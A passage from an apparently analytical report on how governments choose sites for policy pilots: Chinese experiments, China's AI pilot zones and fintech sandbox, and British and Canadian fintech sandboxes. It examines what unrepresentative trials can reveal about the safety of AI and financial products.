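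But He and colleagues identified five typical combinations of characteristics among the pilot cities, two of which described poorer places. They conclude that the government used different cities for different purposes. Xiamen, a rich coastal city, already spent almost twice the national average per person on health and had electronic records covering 95 per cent of its health facilities. Ministers expected it to develop new practices for others to follow. A city like Xiamen may be a good place to invent a reform, but its results are little help in judging whether a poorer city with weaker hospitals could carry it out.

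### Ambition, connections and unrest

Local leaders have a personal interest in successful trials. Wang and Yang found that leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one were no more likely to be.

To see whether ambition affects where trials take place, they estimated each city leader's chance of promotion from factors such as age, rank and time in office. A leader about to retire has little to gain from another success. The same city joined more experiments when its leader had a better chance of promotion. The increase came almost entirely from experiments run by ministries whose local offices answer to local governments, where a city leader can influence the trial and take credit for it. The overall estimate is imprecise and only just significant at the 10 per cent level.

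Ministries also assigned 28.8 per cent more experiments to a province after gaining a minister who had once worked there full-time. The increase appeared only in experiments where the ministry assigned the sites, which suggests favouritism rather than extra applications from the province. The minister may, however, simply trust former colleagues to run the trial properly. The 28.8 per cent estimate, too, is only weakly significant once Wang and Yang control for other differences.

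They calculate that promotion incentives and patronage could account for nearly half of the positive site selection. If so, a ministry could reduce this selection by drawing sites at random. Assigning sites rather than taking volunteers may help, but it does not remove the problem. Of the experiments with assigned sites, 61 per cent passed the test of representativeness, compared with 36 per cent of those with volunteers. Part of this difference may arise because the volunteer experiments had more than twice as many sites, which made a gap easier to detect.

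The central government also avoids running experiments in places with unrest. Prefectures (the level of government between province and county) that had more protests in one year hosted fewer experiments in the next. The effect of a single protest was small, but the pattern was clear, and it was much stronger where the ministry assigned the sites. An official worried about stability has an obvious reason to keep a disruptive reform away from a city where people are already angry. The government then learns less about how the policy works in places where people distrust it.

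### Extra money during the trial

Trial effort is the extra money, staff or attention that a project gets because it is a trial and loses afterwards. Wang and Yang measured the money by matching each experiment to one of six categories of county spending, such as infrastructure or agriculture, and checking whether spending in that category rose when a county joined the experiment. They compared this spending with the county's spending in other categories and with other counties' spending in the same category, so that a general rise in spending would not count as trial effort.

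Each additional experiment raised spending in the relevant category by about 5 per cent, and by more where the local leader had better promotion prospects. When a policy became national, Wang and Yang found no statistically significant increase in counties that had not taken part in the trial. However, their estimate for these counties was about half as large as the one for trial sites, so some extra spending may continue after the national rollout.

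Ambitious leaders also wrote plans that differed more from those of their colleagues in the same experiment. Wang and Yang interpret this as an effort to stand out, and they leave open whether it improved the policies. The differences make the results harder to combine, because the sites are not testing quite the same policy.

### How the government reads the results

The central government could in principle adjust for a site's wealth and extra spending when it judges a trial. Wang and Yang tested whether it does by looking for events that would improve a site's results without improving the policy.

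One such event is a windfall from land. County governments earn revenue when they convert farmland for development. Terrain limits how much land is suitable for building, and national interest rates affect demand, so a change in rates brings more money to some counties than to others, for reasons unrelated to the policy on trial. Wang and Yang isolated this part of the revenue and estimated that a windfall that doubled a site's land revenue in a given year made national adoption 2.9 percentage points more likely.

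They also examined changes of leader after a trial had begun. When the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, national adoption was 7.1 percentage points more likely. Changes of leader before the trial had no such effect.

Wang and Yang conclude that the government mistakes good circumstances for a good policy. The land test is stronger evidence for this than the leadership test, because an ambitious new leader might lobby for the policy as well as work harder on it. Both effects are modest compared with the overall rate of national adoption, which is about half of all completed experiments. But the tests cover only two of the many reasons a site can have a good year.

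Policies also did much less for growth once they became national. Wang and Yang found that the average effect on GDP per person was 74 per cent smaller in other places after rollout than in the trial sites.

Some of that fall would occur even if the trial sites were perfectly representative, because governments adopt policies whose trials went well, and some trials go well through luck that does not recur. But the choice of sites appears to matter too. After rollout, counties benefited more if they resembled the trial sites in income and public finances. A county that was one standard deviation less similar grew by about 0.6 percentage points less, when average growth was about 8 per cent. Wang and Yang looked for the same pattern in leaders' career incentives, but that effect disappears when they compare counties under the same policy.

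### The county fiscal reform

One long experiment, a fiscal reform, shows how the choice of sites can hide losses. Chinese provinces usually govern counties through prefectures. To raise economic growth, the reform let provinces deal with counties directly, which gave the counties more control over their finances.

The experiment began with rich counties. In its first two years, the t-statistic for the difference in GDP per person between trial counties and the rest was as high as 9.1, far above the average for Chinese experiments. The government then moved towards poorer counties, and by 2007 the t-statistic had fallen to −6.2, so the trial counties were clearly poorer than those outside the trial. Towards the end, the trial counties were closer to representative.

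Wang and Yang tracked growth in the counties after they joined the reform. Richer counties gained from it, while growth in poorer ones got worse. The few poorer counties in the early waves lost about as much as those that joined later, so joining late alone does not explain the losses. When Wang and Yang projected the effects onto every county in China, the gains and losses cancelled out.

A made-up example shows how misleading the early sites could be. Suppose the reform adds one percentage point to growth in the richer half of counties and subtracts one in the poorer half. A trial in nine rich counties and one poor one would show an average gain of 0.8 points, although the national average is zero. A representative trial would correctly show an average of zero, but officials might then conclude that the reform was harmless. They would see the harm to poor counties only if they reported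 the results for rich and poor counties separately.

The government ended the experiment in 2015 and never made the reform national policy. In one sense, gradual expansion worked, because the later waves reached the places where the reform did damage. But by 2015 the experiment had covered 1,246 counties in more than ten waves, over more than a decade. Wang and Yang do not establish whether officials ended it because they had noticed the losses in poor counties or for some other reason. If the early waves had included more poor counties, the government could have found the problem while far fewer people were exposed to it.

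### Could the selection be sensible?

Selection of richer places was no weaker in experiments where the government was less committed to the policy and had more to learn. Nearly a third of the experiments had a timetable for national rollout before they began. In those cases, a ministry might have good reasons to start in richer places, such as wanting a demonstration more than a test. But their average t-statistic was 2.12, against 2.95 for experiments without a timetable.

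Experiments that needed several ministries to work together favoured richer places to nearly the same degree as simpler ones did. The preference would probably have been much stronger in the joint experiments if richer places were chosen because they are better at running complicated trials and so produce clearer results.

Wang and Yang also simulated how a government should choose its sites if it wanted to learn, to persuade sceptics and for the policy to do good during the trial. The last aim can justify choosing places where the policy is likely to work. Even when they gave that aim all the weight, fewer than 5 per cent of the best designs had a t-statistic above 1, and none exceeded 2.6, the average for the real experiments. When they let richer counties provide better information and let counties opt out if they expected to lose, selection rose slightly but remained well below the real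 level. The result depends on how well the model captures a government's aims, but it makes the typical Chinese experiment hard to defend as a sensible compromise.

There are better arguments in the government's favour. Selection has declined modestly over the four decades, which suggests that officials may have learned from experience. About 46 per cent of experiments did not become national policy, even though the central government had thought each promising enough to try. Even among those that began with a rollout timetable, only 62 per cent went national. Many trials therefore do more than confirm a decision officials have already made.

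Wang and Yang list several reasons why an experiment might stop, including high costs, local politics, public opposition and a policy that doesn't work, so it doesn't follow that 46 per cent of trials revealed a fault. Because ministries let failures lapse quietly, other officials may never learn which reason applied. The rate also doesn't prove that the right policies survived, since experiments with less representative sites were more likely to lead to national adoption.

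Wang and Yang note that they compare actual trials with better ones, and do not estimate what would have happened without trials. A biased trial can still prevent a disaster if the policy fails badly even in a rich city. Heilmann argues for experimentation largely by comparing it with untested national reform, and Wang and Yang's evidence does not refute that argument.

### From growth to safety

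None of these figures measures harm, so we cannot infer from them that trials miss 74 per cent of safety problems, or that four out of five safety trials take place at easy sites. Growth is an average over a whole county, and a dangerous fault may injure one person in many thousands without changing it.

The incentives are more likely to carry over. If a successful trial helps an official's career and a failed one does not, the official has a reason to prefer a site where faults are unlikely, and little reason to report any faults that do occur. Wang and Yang did not study whether officials conceal failures, so the effect on reporting is an inference from these incentives.

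Extra effort at a trial site can both prevent mistakes and make the remaining ones more likely to be noticed. Suppose an AI system for checking medical prescriptions makes a harmful mistake in one case in 1,000 at an ordinary clinic, where staff notice 30 per cent of such mistakes. At a trial clinic, extra staff clean up the patient records, which halves the rate of mistakes, and check the results more closely, which doubles the share they notice. In 10,000 cases, either clinic would notice about three mistakes, so the trial would expose the fault as readily as ordinary use. But if officials assumed that ordinary clinics would have the trial clinic's error rate, they would expect half as many mistakes as occurred. If they also assumed that staff there would check as closely, they would expect 60 per cent of mistakes to be caught instead of 30.

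Richer sites, like the teaching hospital in the triage example, may make harm less likely but easier to notice. Avoiding places with unrest has no such advantage for learning. Protest is one way a ministry learns that a policy is hurting people, and a trial among contented residents may lack that warning.

Heilmann's findings suggest that safety is harder to achieve through policy experiments than growth. He concludes that experiments worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from new kinds of business, but largely failed to deliver social goods. He thinks those would have required both active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. Safety is closer to a social good. The people it protects are often scattered and may not know they were at risk, while the officials and companies running a trial gain more visibly from expansion.

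### Trials since 2013

Much of this evidence comes from a period when local governments had more freedom. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the fall to ministries that ran fewer experiments after taking direct control of their local offices.

Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found a wider shift towards central control. They used 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020. Over the whole period, 82 per cent of the policies that local governments carried out had started locally. But the share that came from central government rose by 40 per cent after 2013 (about 30 per cent in a later summary, Luo, Wang and Yang 2026). Before 2013, officials who introduced new policies had better promotion prospects. Afterwards this advantage disappeared, and the officials who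 most actively carried out central policies had better prospects instead.

This could narrow the range of places where new ideas get an early test. Chen, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, used county records from 1976 to 2005 and found that the first places to adopt locally initiated reforms were typically on the political periphery, whereas ministers tend to favour well-connected places. Luo and colleagues also found that industrial policies from the centre suited local conditions less well. Their 2026 summary gives the example of wind farms built under central mandates in provinces with little wind.

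In *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, Heffer and Schubert (2023) dispute that experimentation has declined. They analysed more than 3,000 regulations from ten cities between 2010 and 2019 and measured the share that authorised, called for or built on a trial, pilot, model or demonstration. That share dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014 but had picked up again by 2016, and over the decade it rose in all but one city.

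Both accounts could be right. Wang and Yang counted experiments that central ministries coordinated, while Heffer and Schubert measured how often city regulations involved experimentation of any kind. Heffer and Schubert's measure also includes demonstrations, so it may partly reflect officials copying approved models or using language their superiors want to hear.

Heffer and Schubert argue that local leaders' reasons for experimenting have changed. Leaders once experimented because they were allowed to, and later because it could earn them a promotion. Under Xi Jinping, they can face punishment for failing to experiment, and also for an experiment that misses its targets or crosses a political line. This may produce more trials, but it gives officials a stronger motive to choose safe subjects and easy sites.

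Some trials have also become more formal. *Institutionalized trial and error* (Liu and Huang, 2025) studies the zones where China tests rural reforms, such as changes to land rights. Since 2010, local governments have had to submit a written programme for review by the province and then by several central bodies. If a trial would break existing law, the national legislature must first suspend the relevant articles, as it did for land reform in 33 zones in 2015. Officials and outside experts assess the results, and an annual report covers disappointing projects as well as successes.

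Between 2010 and 2019, 144 of the 226 projects in these zones directly affected national or provincial legislation. Liu and Huang take this as a sign that the zones still work as policy laboratories, although the figure does not show whether each law spread a successful reform or fixed a problem. Under the new rules, a zone loses its status if evaluators twice rate it unqualified to continue, so local officials have a reason to hide problems from them.

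## What have China's AI and fintech pilots reported?

China now applies its pilot system to AI and digital finance. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology began approving AI pilot zones, where local governments promote the technology and try out policies for it. In December of that year the central bank, the People's Bank of China, opened a fintech sandbox. In 2021 the government added bases for experiments in "intelligent social governance", which study AI's effects on society.

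### How a city becomes an AI pilot zone

The ministry created seven zones in 2019 and four more in March 2020, and it planned about 20 by 2023, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, an economic study of company shares, reports a total of 18.

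The *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, required cities to apply. A city drew up a plan, the provincial government reviewed it, and the ministry asked a group of experts to assess it. The ministry then made the final choice, aiming in part to spread the zones across the country.

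The published criteria favoured cities that were already strong in AI. An applicant needed AI research institutes, several high-level research teams, data centres and a special fund for AI. Its core AI industry had to be worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time) and related industries more than 20 billion yuan.

Wang and Yang had to infer from economic data that pilot sites were chosen from places already likely to do well. For the AI zones, the ministry made such advantages a condition of entry. A rough comparison of incomes also suggests this kind of selection. Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou became zones, and in 2019 their output per person was roughly twice the national average. Chongqing, a zone in the less developed west, was only slightly above the average.

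Counties could also apply, but only if they had "obvious advantages" in the AI industry. The criteria make sense for some purposes, since testing a policy on AI research requires a city with AI researchers. But the guidelines also ask the zones to demonstrate AI in medical care, education, transport and elderly care, and many places that later adopt these systems will have worse data and fewer engineers than the zones.

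### What the zones must record

The guidelines set four tasks: demonstrating AI applications, testing policies, running experiments on the social effects of AI, and building infrastructure. The policy tests may cover data protection and security management, so safety is within the programme's scope. The local government must send the ministry a report on its work by the end of each December, after a provincial review. The ministry evaluates the zone "in due course".

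But the 2019 guidelines don't require zones to count accidents or errors, or anyone to publish the yearly reports. They also don't specify when the ministry should stop a trial or remove a zone from the programme. The rural reform zones that Liu and Huang studied have stricter rules on reporting disappointing results and removing weak zones.

The guidelines are more specific about good news. Officials must promptly publicise "new progress, new results, and new breakthroughs", and each zone must propose practices that other places can adopt. Unlike an ordinary experimentation point, an AI pilot zone must be both a trial and a model from the start, which makes it awkward for a city to report that something went badly.

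China's Ministry of Science and Technology replaced these rules a year later with its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020). The new guidelines kept the combination of demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments, but put more emphasis on solving major problems in AI research and in bringing AI to market.

Some local plans were more openly promotional. The Chongqing municipal government's June 2020 implementation plan for its pilot zone listed demonstration as a guiding principle. The plan aimed to modernise the city's car, motorcycle and electronics industries and to build a brand for its "smart" industry. Officials following such a plan would probably judge the zone by how much its industries grew.

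The zones may still have found faults and reported them only to the ministry, which is supposed to receive a report from every zone each year.

### Growth, resilience and share prices

Economists have used the zones as a natural experiment. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in zone cities with the change in other cities over the same period:

effect = (zones after − zones before) − (others after − others before)

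If a score rises from 50 to 58 in the zone cities and from 40 to 45 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 8 − 5, or 3 points. The subtraction removes any lasting gap between the two groups, such as the zones' greater initial wealth, but it doesn't correct for zones that were already improving faster. The ministry chose cities with thriving AI industries, and some of these might have improved faster than other cities even without the programme.

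*Unlocking Green Growth* (2026) applies the method to 267 cities from 2007 to 2023. It measures green economic efficiency, which compares a city's economic output with the resources it uses and the pollution it produces. Efficiency improved in the zones, and the effect was stronger in inland cities. Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, studied 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and found that zone status raised a composite index of urban resilience by 0.038. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* reports that companies in zone cities had a lower risk of a sudden share price collapse.

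None of these outcomes measures harm from AI. A city's resilience index, which sounds closest to safety, could rise even while an AI triage tool in its hospitals kept missing the same type of heart attack. *Unlocking Green Growth* reviews other studies of China's AI policies, which also focus mainly on innovation, productivity, finance and the environment.

It is also unclear which part of the programme produced the gains. *Unlocking Green Growth* describes a zone as a package of infrastructure investment, subsidies and institutional reforms, and the ministry's guidelines call for more local government spending. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the extra money and effort put into the pilot. A city that adopted the same AI systems without the extra money might gain much less.

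### Experiments on the effects of AI on society

The social experiments come closer to studying harm. The 2019 guidelines call for long-term projects that keep "objective records" of how AI affects people's behaviour, employment and incomes. A short product test would miss most of these effects.

Su Jun, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in a 2021 article for such experiments as a step towards governing an "intelligent society". *Towards an Intelligent Society* (迈向智能社会), a book chapter from the university's press, cites his article and warns that AI poses serious challenges to privacy, ethics and law.

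The bases for intelligent social governance were meant to put the idea into practice, and some of them specialise in education. *Smart Education Newsletter* (2022), from the Ministry of Education's Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base, partly serves these education bases and devoted an issue to social experiments with AI in schools. One contributor wrote about improving the ethical governance of AI. Others presented AI as a force for educational reform and the experiments as a way to support "high-quality development" in education. The bases thus have the same mixture of aims as other pilots, even though they study the effect of AI on people.

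A well-designed experiment of this kind could find harms that a product test cannot. Suppose 40 schools want an AI homework tutor, and researchers randomly choose 20 to get it first. For three years, they test pupils in all 40 schools without the tutor's help. If pupils who use the tutor get better homework marks but do worse in these tests, it may be weakening their ability to work alone. The vendor's own figures might show only the better homework marks. The researchers could not draw this conclusion if the education authority gave the tutor to its best schools or ended the study after one term.

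### Who enters the central bank's sandbox

Outsiders know more about the fintech sandbox, because the authorities publish each project's name when it enters. The sandbox began in Beijing, and in April 2020 the central bank extended it to Shanghai and five other cities and districts. By the end of September 2021, 16 provinces and municipalities had joined, with close to 120 projects in total, according to the news site China Banking News.

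*The Sandbox Approach to FinTech Regulation* (Han and Xu, 2022) gives the most detailed account. The State Council approved the early locations, and the central bank's local branches run most of the schemes. The early locations include poorer areas as well as financial centres, so the fintech sandbox covers a wider range of places than the entry criteria for the AI zones would allow.

Only institutions with a financial licence may apply to China's sandbox, a central bank official, Li Wei, explained in December 2019, whereas the British sandbox also admits unlicensed firms. Tang (2019) reported in *Unlike UK's Regulatory Sandbox, China's Is Only for Licensed Firms, PBOC Says* that Li said China wanted to "standardize and guide" innovation rather than just encourage it. Technology companies can take part through a licensed partner. Tencent, which owns WeChat, entered the Shanghai sandbox with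 the Bank of Communications.

Banks were involved in 73 of the 80 sandbox projects under way in January 2021, and the six largest state-owned banks took part in 28, China Banking News (2021) reported. The first eight projects in Shanghai, which the insurer CPIC (2020) lists, included a bank's use of AI to finance companies in a supply chain and several services for small businesses. Han and Xu counted 119 tests by October 2021, about 90 per cent of them in digital lending. Most of the tests applied new technology to an existing product, for example to make apps work in local dialects.

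Admitting only licensed firms protects customers, but it excludes the type of company behind one of China's worst fintech failures. Peer-to-peer platforms, which matched savers with borrowers online, thrived between 2011 and 2015. In 2016 the banking regulator reported that at least 40 per cent of them were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. Mass closures continued until late 2020. A sandbox made up of established banks is unlikely to show regulators how an unlicensed newcomer might fail.

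Apart from the licence requirement, Han and Xu found little public information about how regulators choose projects or communicate with firms during a test. They also report that in Suzhou and Shenzhen, local branches of the central bank joined commercial banks as applicants. The central bank, which supervised those tests, therefore had a stake in their success.

### How sandbox tests ended

According to China Banking News, the first four projects to complete testing were a supply chain finance service that tracks goods through connected devices, a blockchain service for business finance, an online bank's AIBankInside project and a credit-reporting service. It called all four successful and mentioned no fault, customer loss or change to a product. Han and Xu report that seven tests had finished by October 2021, 6 per cent of the total, and say it was unclear what happened to these projects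 next. Chinese regulators also seemed reluctant to explain how a test would end.

Even if all seven projects had worked well, they would be weak evidence of safety. If they were a random sample, the true share of faulty projects could still be as high as 35 per cent, by the same calculation as for the benefits claims. They were probably not a random sample, because a project with problems is likely to take longer to finish.

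The focus on lending makes early results even less informative. If a bank uses a new model to approve two-year loans to small firms, and the model overestimates how many can repay, a one-year test may still look excellent because few borrowers will default in the first months. The losses could also stay hidden until a recession. Regulators would learn more if they followed the loans until repayment and compared them with loans approved under the bank's old method.

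Firms may have told regulators about faults in private. According to CPIC (2020), the sandbox's official aims include tolerance for failed experiments and better communication between regulators, firms and the public. But Han and Xu doubt that published results from Chinese pilots are reliable, because local officials who want promotion have reasons to exaggerate success and let failures go unreported. Their argument is about Chinese pilots in general, and they do not identify a sandbox project whose failure officials concealed.

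The government still presents the sandbox as an achievement. At a press conference on Beijing's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, a city finance official, Zeng Linfeng, listed it among more than ten pioneering pilots, according to Huang Yanming of the news agency ET Net. Huang's article gives figures for the growth in lending to technology companies, but none for faults found through the sandbox.

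### From local trials to national AI rules

Under the 2019 guidelines, pilot zones can influence national policy by proposing measures that could work elsewhere, which the ministry refines and offers to the whole country as examples. This procedure suits measures that succeeded, such as a subsidy or a data-sharing scheme. Safety lessons are often warnings, such as "don't use this system where records are incomplete". The guidelines include no equivalent procedure for passing these on.

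A newer pilot deals more directly with AI governance. In May 2026 a commentary in China Daily described a programme to develop rules for particular industries and then extend them nationwide. According to the commentary, regulators will gain experience from real applications and set "red lines" in sectors that affect daily life. These are the government's hopes for the pilot, so it is not yet an example of a local trial changing a national rule.

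The government is also trying out a national rule on AI ethics. It released a final trial version in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. Under the earlier draft, ethics committees would review AI projects before approving them, then again at least once a year in most cases. Projects that need a second opinion from outside experts would face a new review every six months. Committees would normally have to finish emergency reviews within 72 hours.

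Unlike the pilot zones' entry criteria, repeated reviews could catch a fault that appears only after approval. But a committee can act only on what it learns about a project, and in the triage example nobody recorded the nurse's correction.

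## What did fintech sandboxes teach regulators about risk?

Outsiders can learn far more about Britain's fintech sandbox than about China's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published its entry criteria, the names of the firms it accepts and several reviews of its own work. Economists have used those names to study what happened to the firms afterwards. Most of this evidence is about how the firms fared, and less is about dangers to their customers.

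### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and serve the UK market, it must be genuinely new, and it must offer consumers a clear benefit. The firm must be ready to test the product on real customers and need the sandbox's support to do so.

At first the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. It has taken applications at any time since 2021, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test. Most start-ups need a licence, and the FCA usually grants a restricted one that covers only the agreed test and can limit the number or type of customers. The FCA can also waive a rule, explain how a rule applies to the product, or issue a letter promising not to take enforcement action.

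Before testing begins, the firm must have a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. A test normally lasts about six months, and the firm then has three months to send the FCA a final report. If the test went well, the firm can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

The FCA promises in *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* not to share information about a firm's proposal with outsiders unless the firm consents or the law requires it. This encourages firms to be frank, but it also means the FCA could learn of a fault that other firms and foreign regulators never hear about.

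### Who gets in

By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27 per cent, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report. It has since become more selective. Its *Innovation Insights* gives an acceptance rate of 13 per cent for 2025, which works out at about 12 firms.

Regulators are less likely to admit a firm to a sandbox if its product could harm consumers or markets, or if its plan for compensating customers is weak. These criteria are reasonable because the trials involve real people, but they exclude some of the most dangerous products before testing starts. A low rate of harm in the sandbox is therefore weak evidence about the risks of fintech in general.

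The other criteria exclude firms for reasons unrelated to danger. A company with a large compliance department has a weaker case for support. The FCA often rejects "buy now, pay later" products and peer-to-peer lending because they have become conventional or their benefits are unclear. A conventional product can still do harm, as China's peer-to-peer platforms did on a large scale. The FCA will seldom learn about such firms from the sandbox, though it has other ways of supervising them.

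Other companies also influence which tests happen. Nine of the 50 firms in the first two cohorts never began testing, in some cases because they could not secure a partner. Banks refused accounts to several firms, especially those that used digital currencies or wanted to handle payments. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often couldn't meet the capital requirements, so they could test only as intermediaries for an established insurer. The sandbox therefore gave the FCA little chance to see how a new insurer might run out of money.

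### What the FCA counted as success

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reviewed the sandbox's first year. Three of the scheme's four aims were to help firms reach the market faster, raise money and test more products. The review found that 75 per cent of firms in the first cohort had completed testing. About 90 per cent of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent had received investment during or after their tests.

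The fourth aim was to build consumer protection into new products. As signs of success, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, that it had worked with firms on tailored ones, and that one firm had successfully used its exit plan. That firm closed its test because too few customers wanted the product. The review mentions no test stopped because of a risk to customers.

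About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort made major changes to their business models before launch. Some may have done so because they found a danger, but the FCA does not give their reasons. It notes that many firms used their tests to try out prices and measure demand.

*The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (FCA, 2019) reported that 76 per cent of the firms that tested in the first cohort were still active in the UK, compared with 57 per cent of rejected applicants. The FCA acknowledged that it could not easily show that its support had caused better results. It had chosen the firms, so they may have had better prospects from the start. Survival is also a poor measure of safety, because a firm can prosper by selling a product that harms its customers.

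One test in the first cohort had a comparison group. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti offered customers automated rules to help them save. These customers saved about 20 per cent more than similar people outside the trial. The obvious danger is that automated saving leaves a customer without enough cash to pay a bill, and the FCA's account gives no figure for that.

### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

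Two groups of economists have tried to separate the sandbox's effect from the FCA's choice of firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. Entry also increased their survival rates and the number of patents they obtained.

The working paper *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA accepted later. This was possible because the first five cohorts entered at different times between November 2016 and April 2019. Both groups passed the same selection, so a gap that opens between them when the first group enters is more likely to come from the sandbox than from the quality of the firms.

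The main sample had 56 start-ups, which raised money in about 6 per cent of quarters. Entering the sandbox increased that share by about three percentage points, which is the source of the 50 per cent figure. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 of the start-ups with 158 firms outside the sandbox of similar age, industry and location, and got almost the same results.

In 2020 they wrote that it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability. In the 2024 version they added that their results "do not necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing".

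The extra money may also reflect the FCA's "stamp of approval" more than anything that happened in the tests. Cornelli and colleagues believe that both approval and advice matter, because entry reassured investors about a firm's quality and case officers made the rules easier to follow. Firms gained less from the sandbox if their chief executive had a background in law, which suggests that the advice helped. But fundraising rose in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so at least some investors were probably responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm.

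*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) puts more weight on selection, the possibility that firms entering the sandbox were already better at raising money. It compares 38 sandbox firms with 38 other firms of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms raised money in 17 per cent of quarters and the others in 13 per cent, but the sandbox firms were no more likely to raise money after entry than before. A comparison of only sandbox firms that entered at different times, as in Cornelli and colleagues' study, gave a similar result.

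Hellmann and colleagues think differences in the statistical models may explain part of the disagreement. Their samples are also small enough to miss a moderate benefit.

The second study did find that more start-ups entered an industry, and more of them raised money, in the year after a sandbox firm appeared in it, perhaps because newcomers can copy arrangements the regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the same treatment. That is good for competition, but if the quizzes protected investors poorly, platforms that copied them would have the same weakness.

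### Allen's case against sandboxes

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that ten years of fintech sandboxes give governments little reason to set up similar schemes for AI. Her first point is that the evidence above on funding, patents and survival shows benefits to firms, but does not show that the public gained or that regulation improved.

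Her next premise is that regulators learn from an unrepresentative group. Firms choose to apply, so regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about companies that designed their products to comply with existing law and need no help, or about companies that claim the law doesn't apply to them. The regulator then selects among the applicants, often without clear criteria.

Allen also expects sandboxes to increase regulatory capture, in which officials come to put an industry's interests before the public's. A regulator that gets most of its information from a firm may adopt the firm's view of the risks, particularly if its own staff do not understand the technology. The regulator has also chosen the firm for the sandbox and shares some responsibility for its success.

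Finally, Allen argues that this loyalty makes knowledge harder to share, because a regulator that wants its own firms to do well may be reluctant to tell other authorities what went wrong. She compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across their responsibilities.

She concludes that regulators could learn much of what sandboxes teach them through advice offices, without relaxing any rules. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations office and the University of Cambridge, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

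The published studies support Allen's first premise, and the FCA's entry criteria support the second. Her argument about capture is less certain because she infers it mainly from regulators' incentives and does not show that sandbox officials overlooked particular dangers. The British scheme also relaxes the rules less than her general description suggests, since firms must still meet the FCA's basic conditions for a licence. Allen's doubts about whether generative AI is useful look less plausible now, but her argument about what regulators can learn does not depend on them.

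An advice office can tell a firm which rules apply, but it can't show what an algorithm will recommend to a real customer with unusual finances, a limit she doesn't discuss.

### Safeguards in the British tests

The best evidence for the sandbox comes from tests of robo-advice, in which software recommends investments or ways to manage debt. In most tests, the FCA had qualified advisers check the software's recommendations. In one, an experienced adviser sat with each customer and corrected the advice where necessary before the customer received it. The firm could then change the algorithm. In another, customers received their report automatically but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had approved it.

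These arrangements allowed mistakes to happen without hurting anyone. The firm could also learn about safety from an adviser's corrections if it used them to improve the software, unlike the nurse's unrecorded correction in the triage example. But the FCA does not report how many recommendations the advisers changed, so another firm with similar software can't tell from the review whether to expect one bad recommendation in ten or one in a thousand.

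Tests of digital currencies produced clearer lessons. Several firms sent money abroad by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. One firm's transfers to South Africa all arrived within an hour, and its rates were better than those of every competitor it checked. But the tests also revealed that transfer times were unpredictable, the currencies changed in value, and firms could not always find an exchange to complete the conversion. In many of these tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee customers a full refund if money went missing.

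In other cases the FCA foresaw a danger that the test was unlikely to reveal. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or provide an interest-free loan for 95 per cent of its value. The FCA required it to hold extra capital in case it had to make many such loans at once. That would be most likely in a housing slump, which probably wouldn't happen during a six-month test. Even in a normal market, the test would end before the 90 days were up for any customer who joined in the last three months.

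Laka, a bicycle insurer, charged its customers each month according to the cost of their claims. For its test, it capped the monthly premium so that a run of thefts could not produce an unlimited bill. It now sells the insurance more widely under a full licence.

Supervised tests can therefore make products safer, even if funding studies don't measure this. But these examples all come from the FCA's own accounts, and it had a reason to pick favourable ones. In them, the regulator also added protections more often than it discovered unexpected dangers.

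### Crypto platforms in Canada

Research on Canada suggests that regulators find unfamiliar risks much harder to anticipate. Allen draws on a study by Doug Sarro, another law professor, of how provincial securities regulators used sandboxes to supervise crypto trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to draw public attention to their inaction.

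The British safeguards fit the first part of this pattern. Extra capital, refunds, premium caps and a second opinion from a professional are established ways to deal with familiar risks. They work well when software gives the kind of bad advice a human adviser might give. A regulator that relies on analogy is more likely to miss a failure with no human equivalent, such as thousands of copies of the same model advising their users to sell at the same time.

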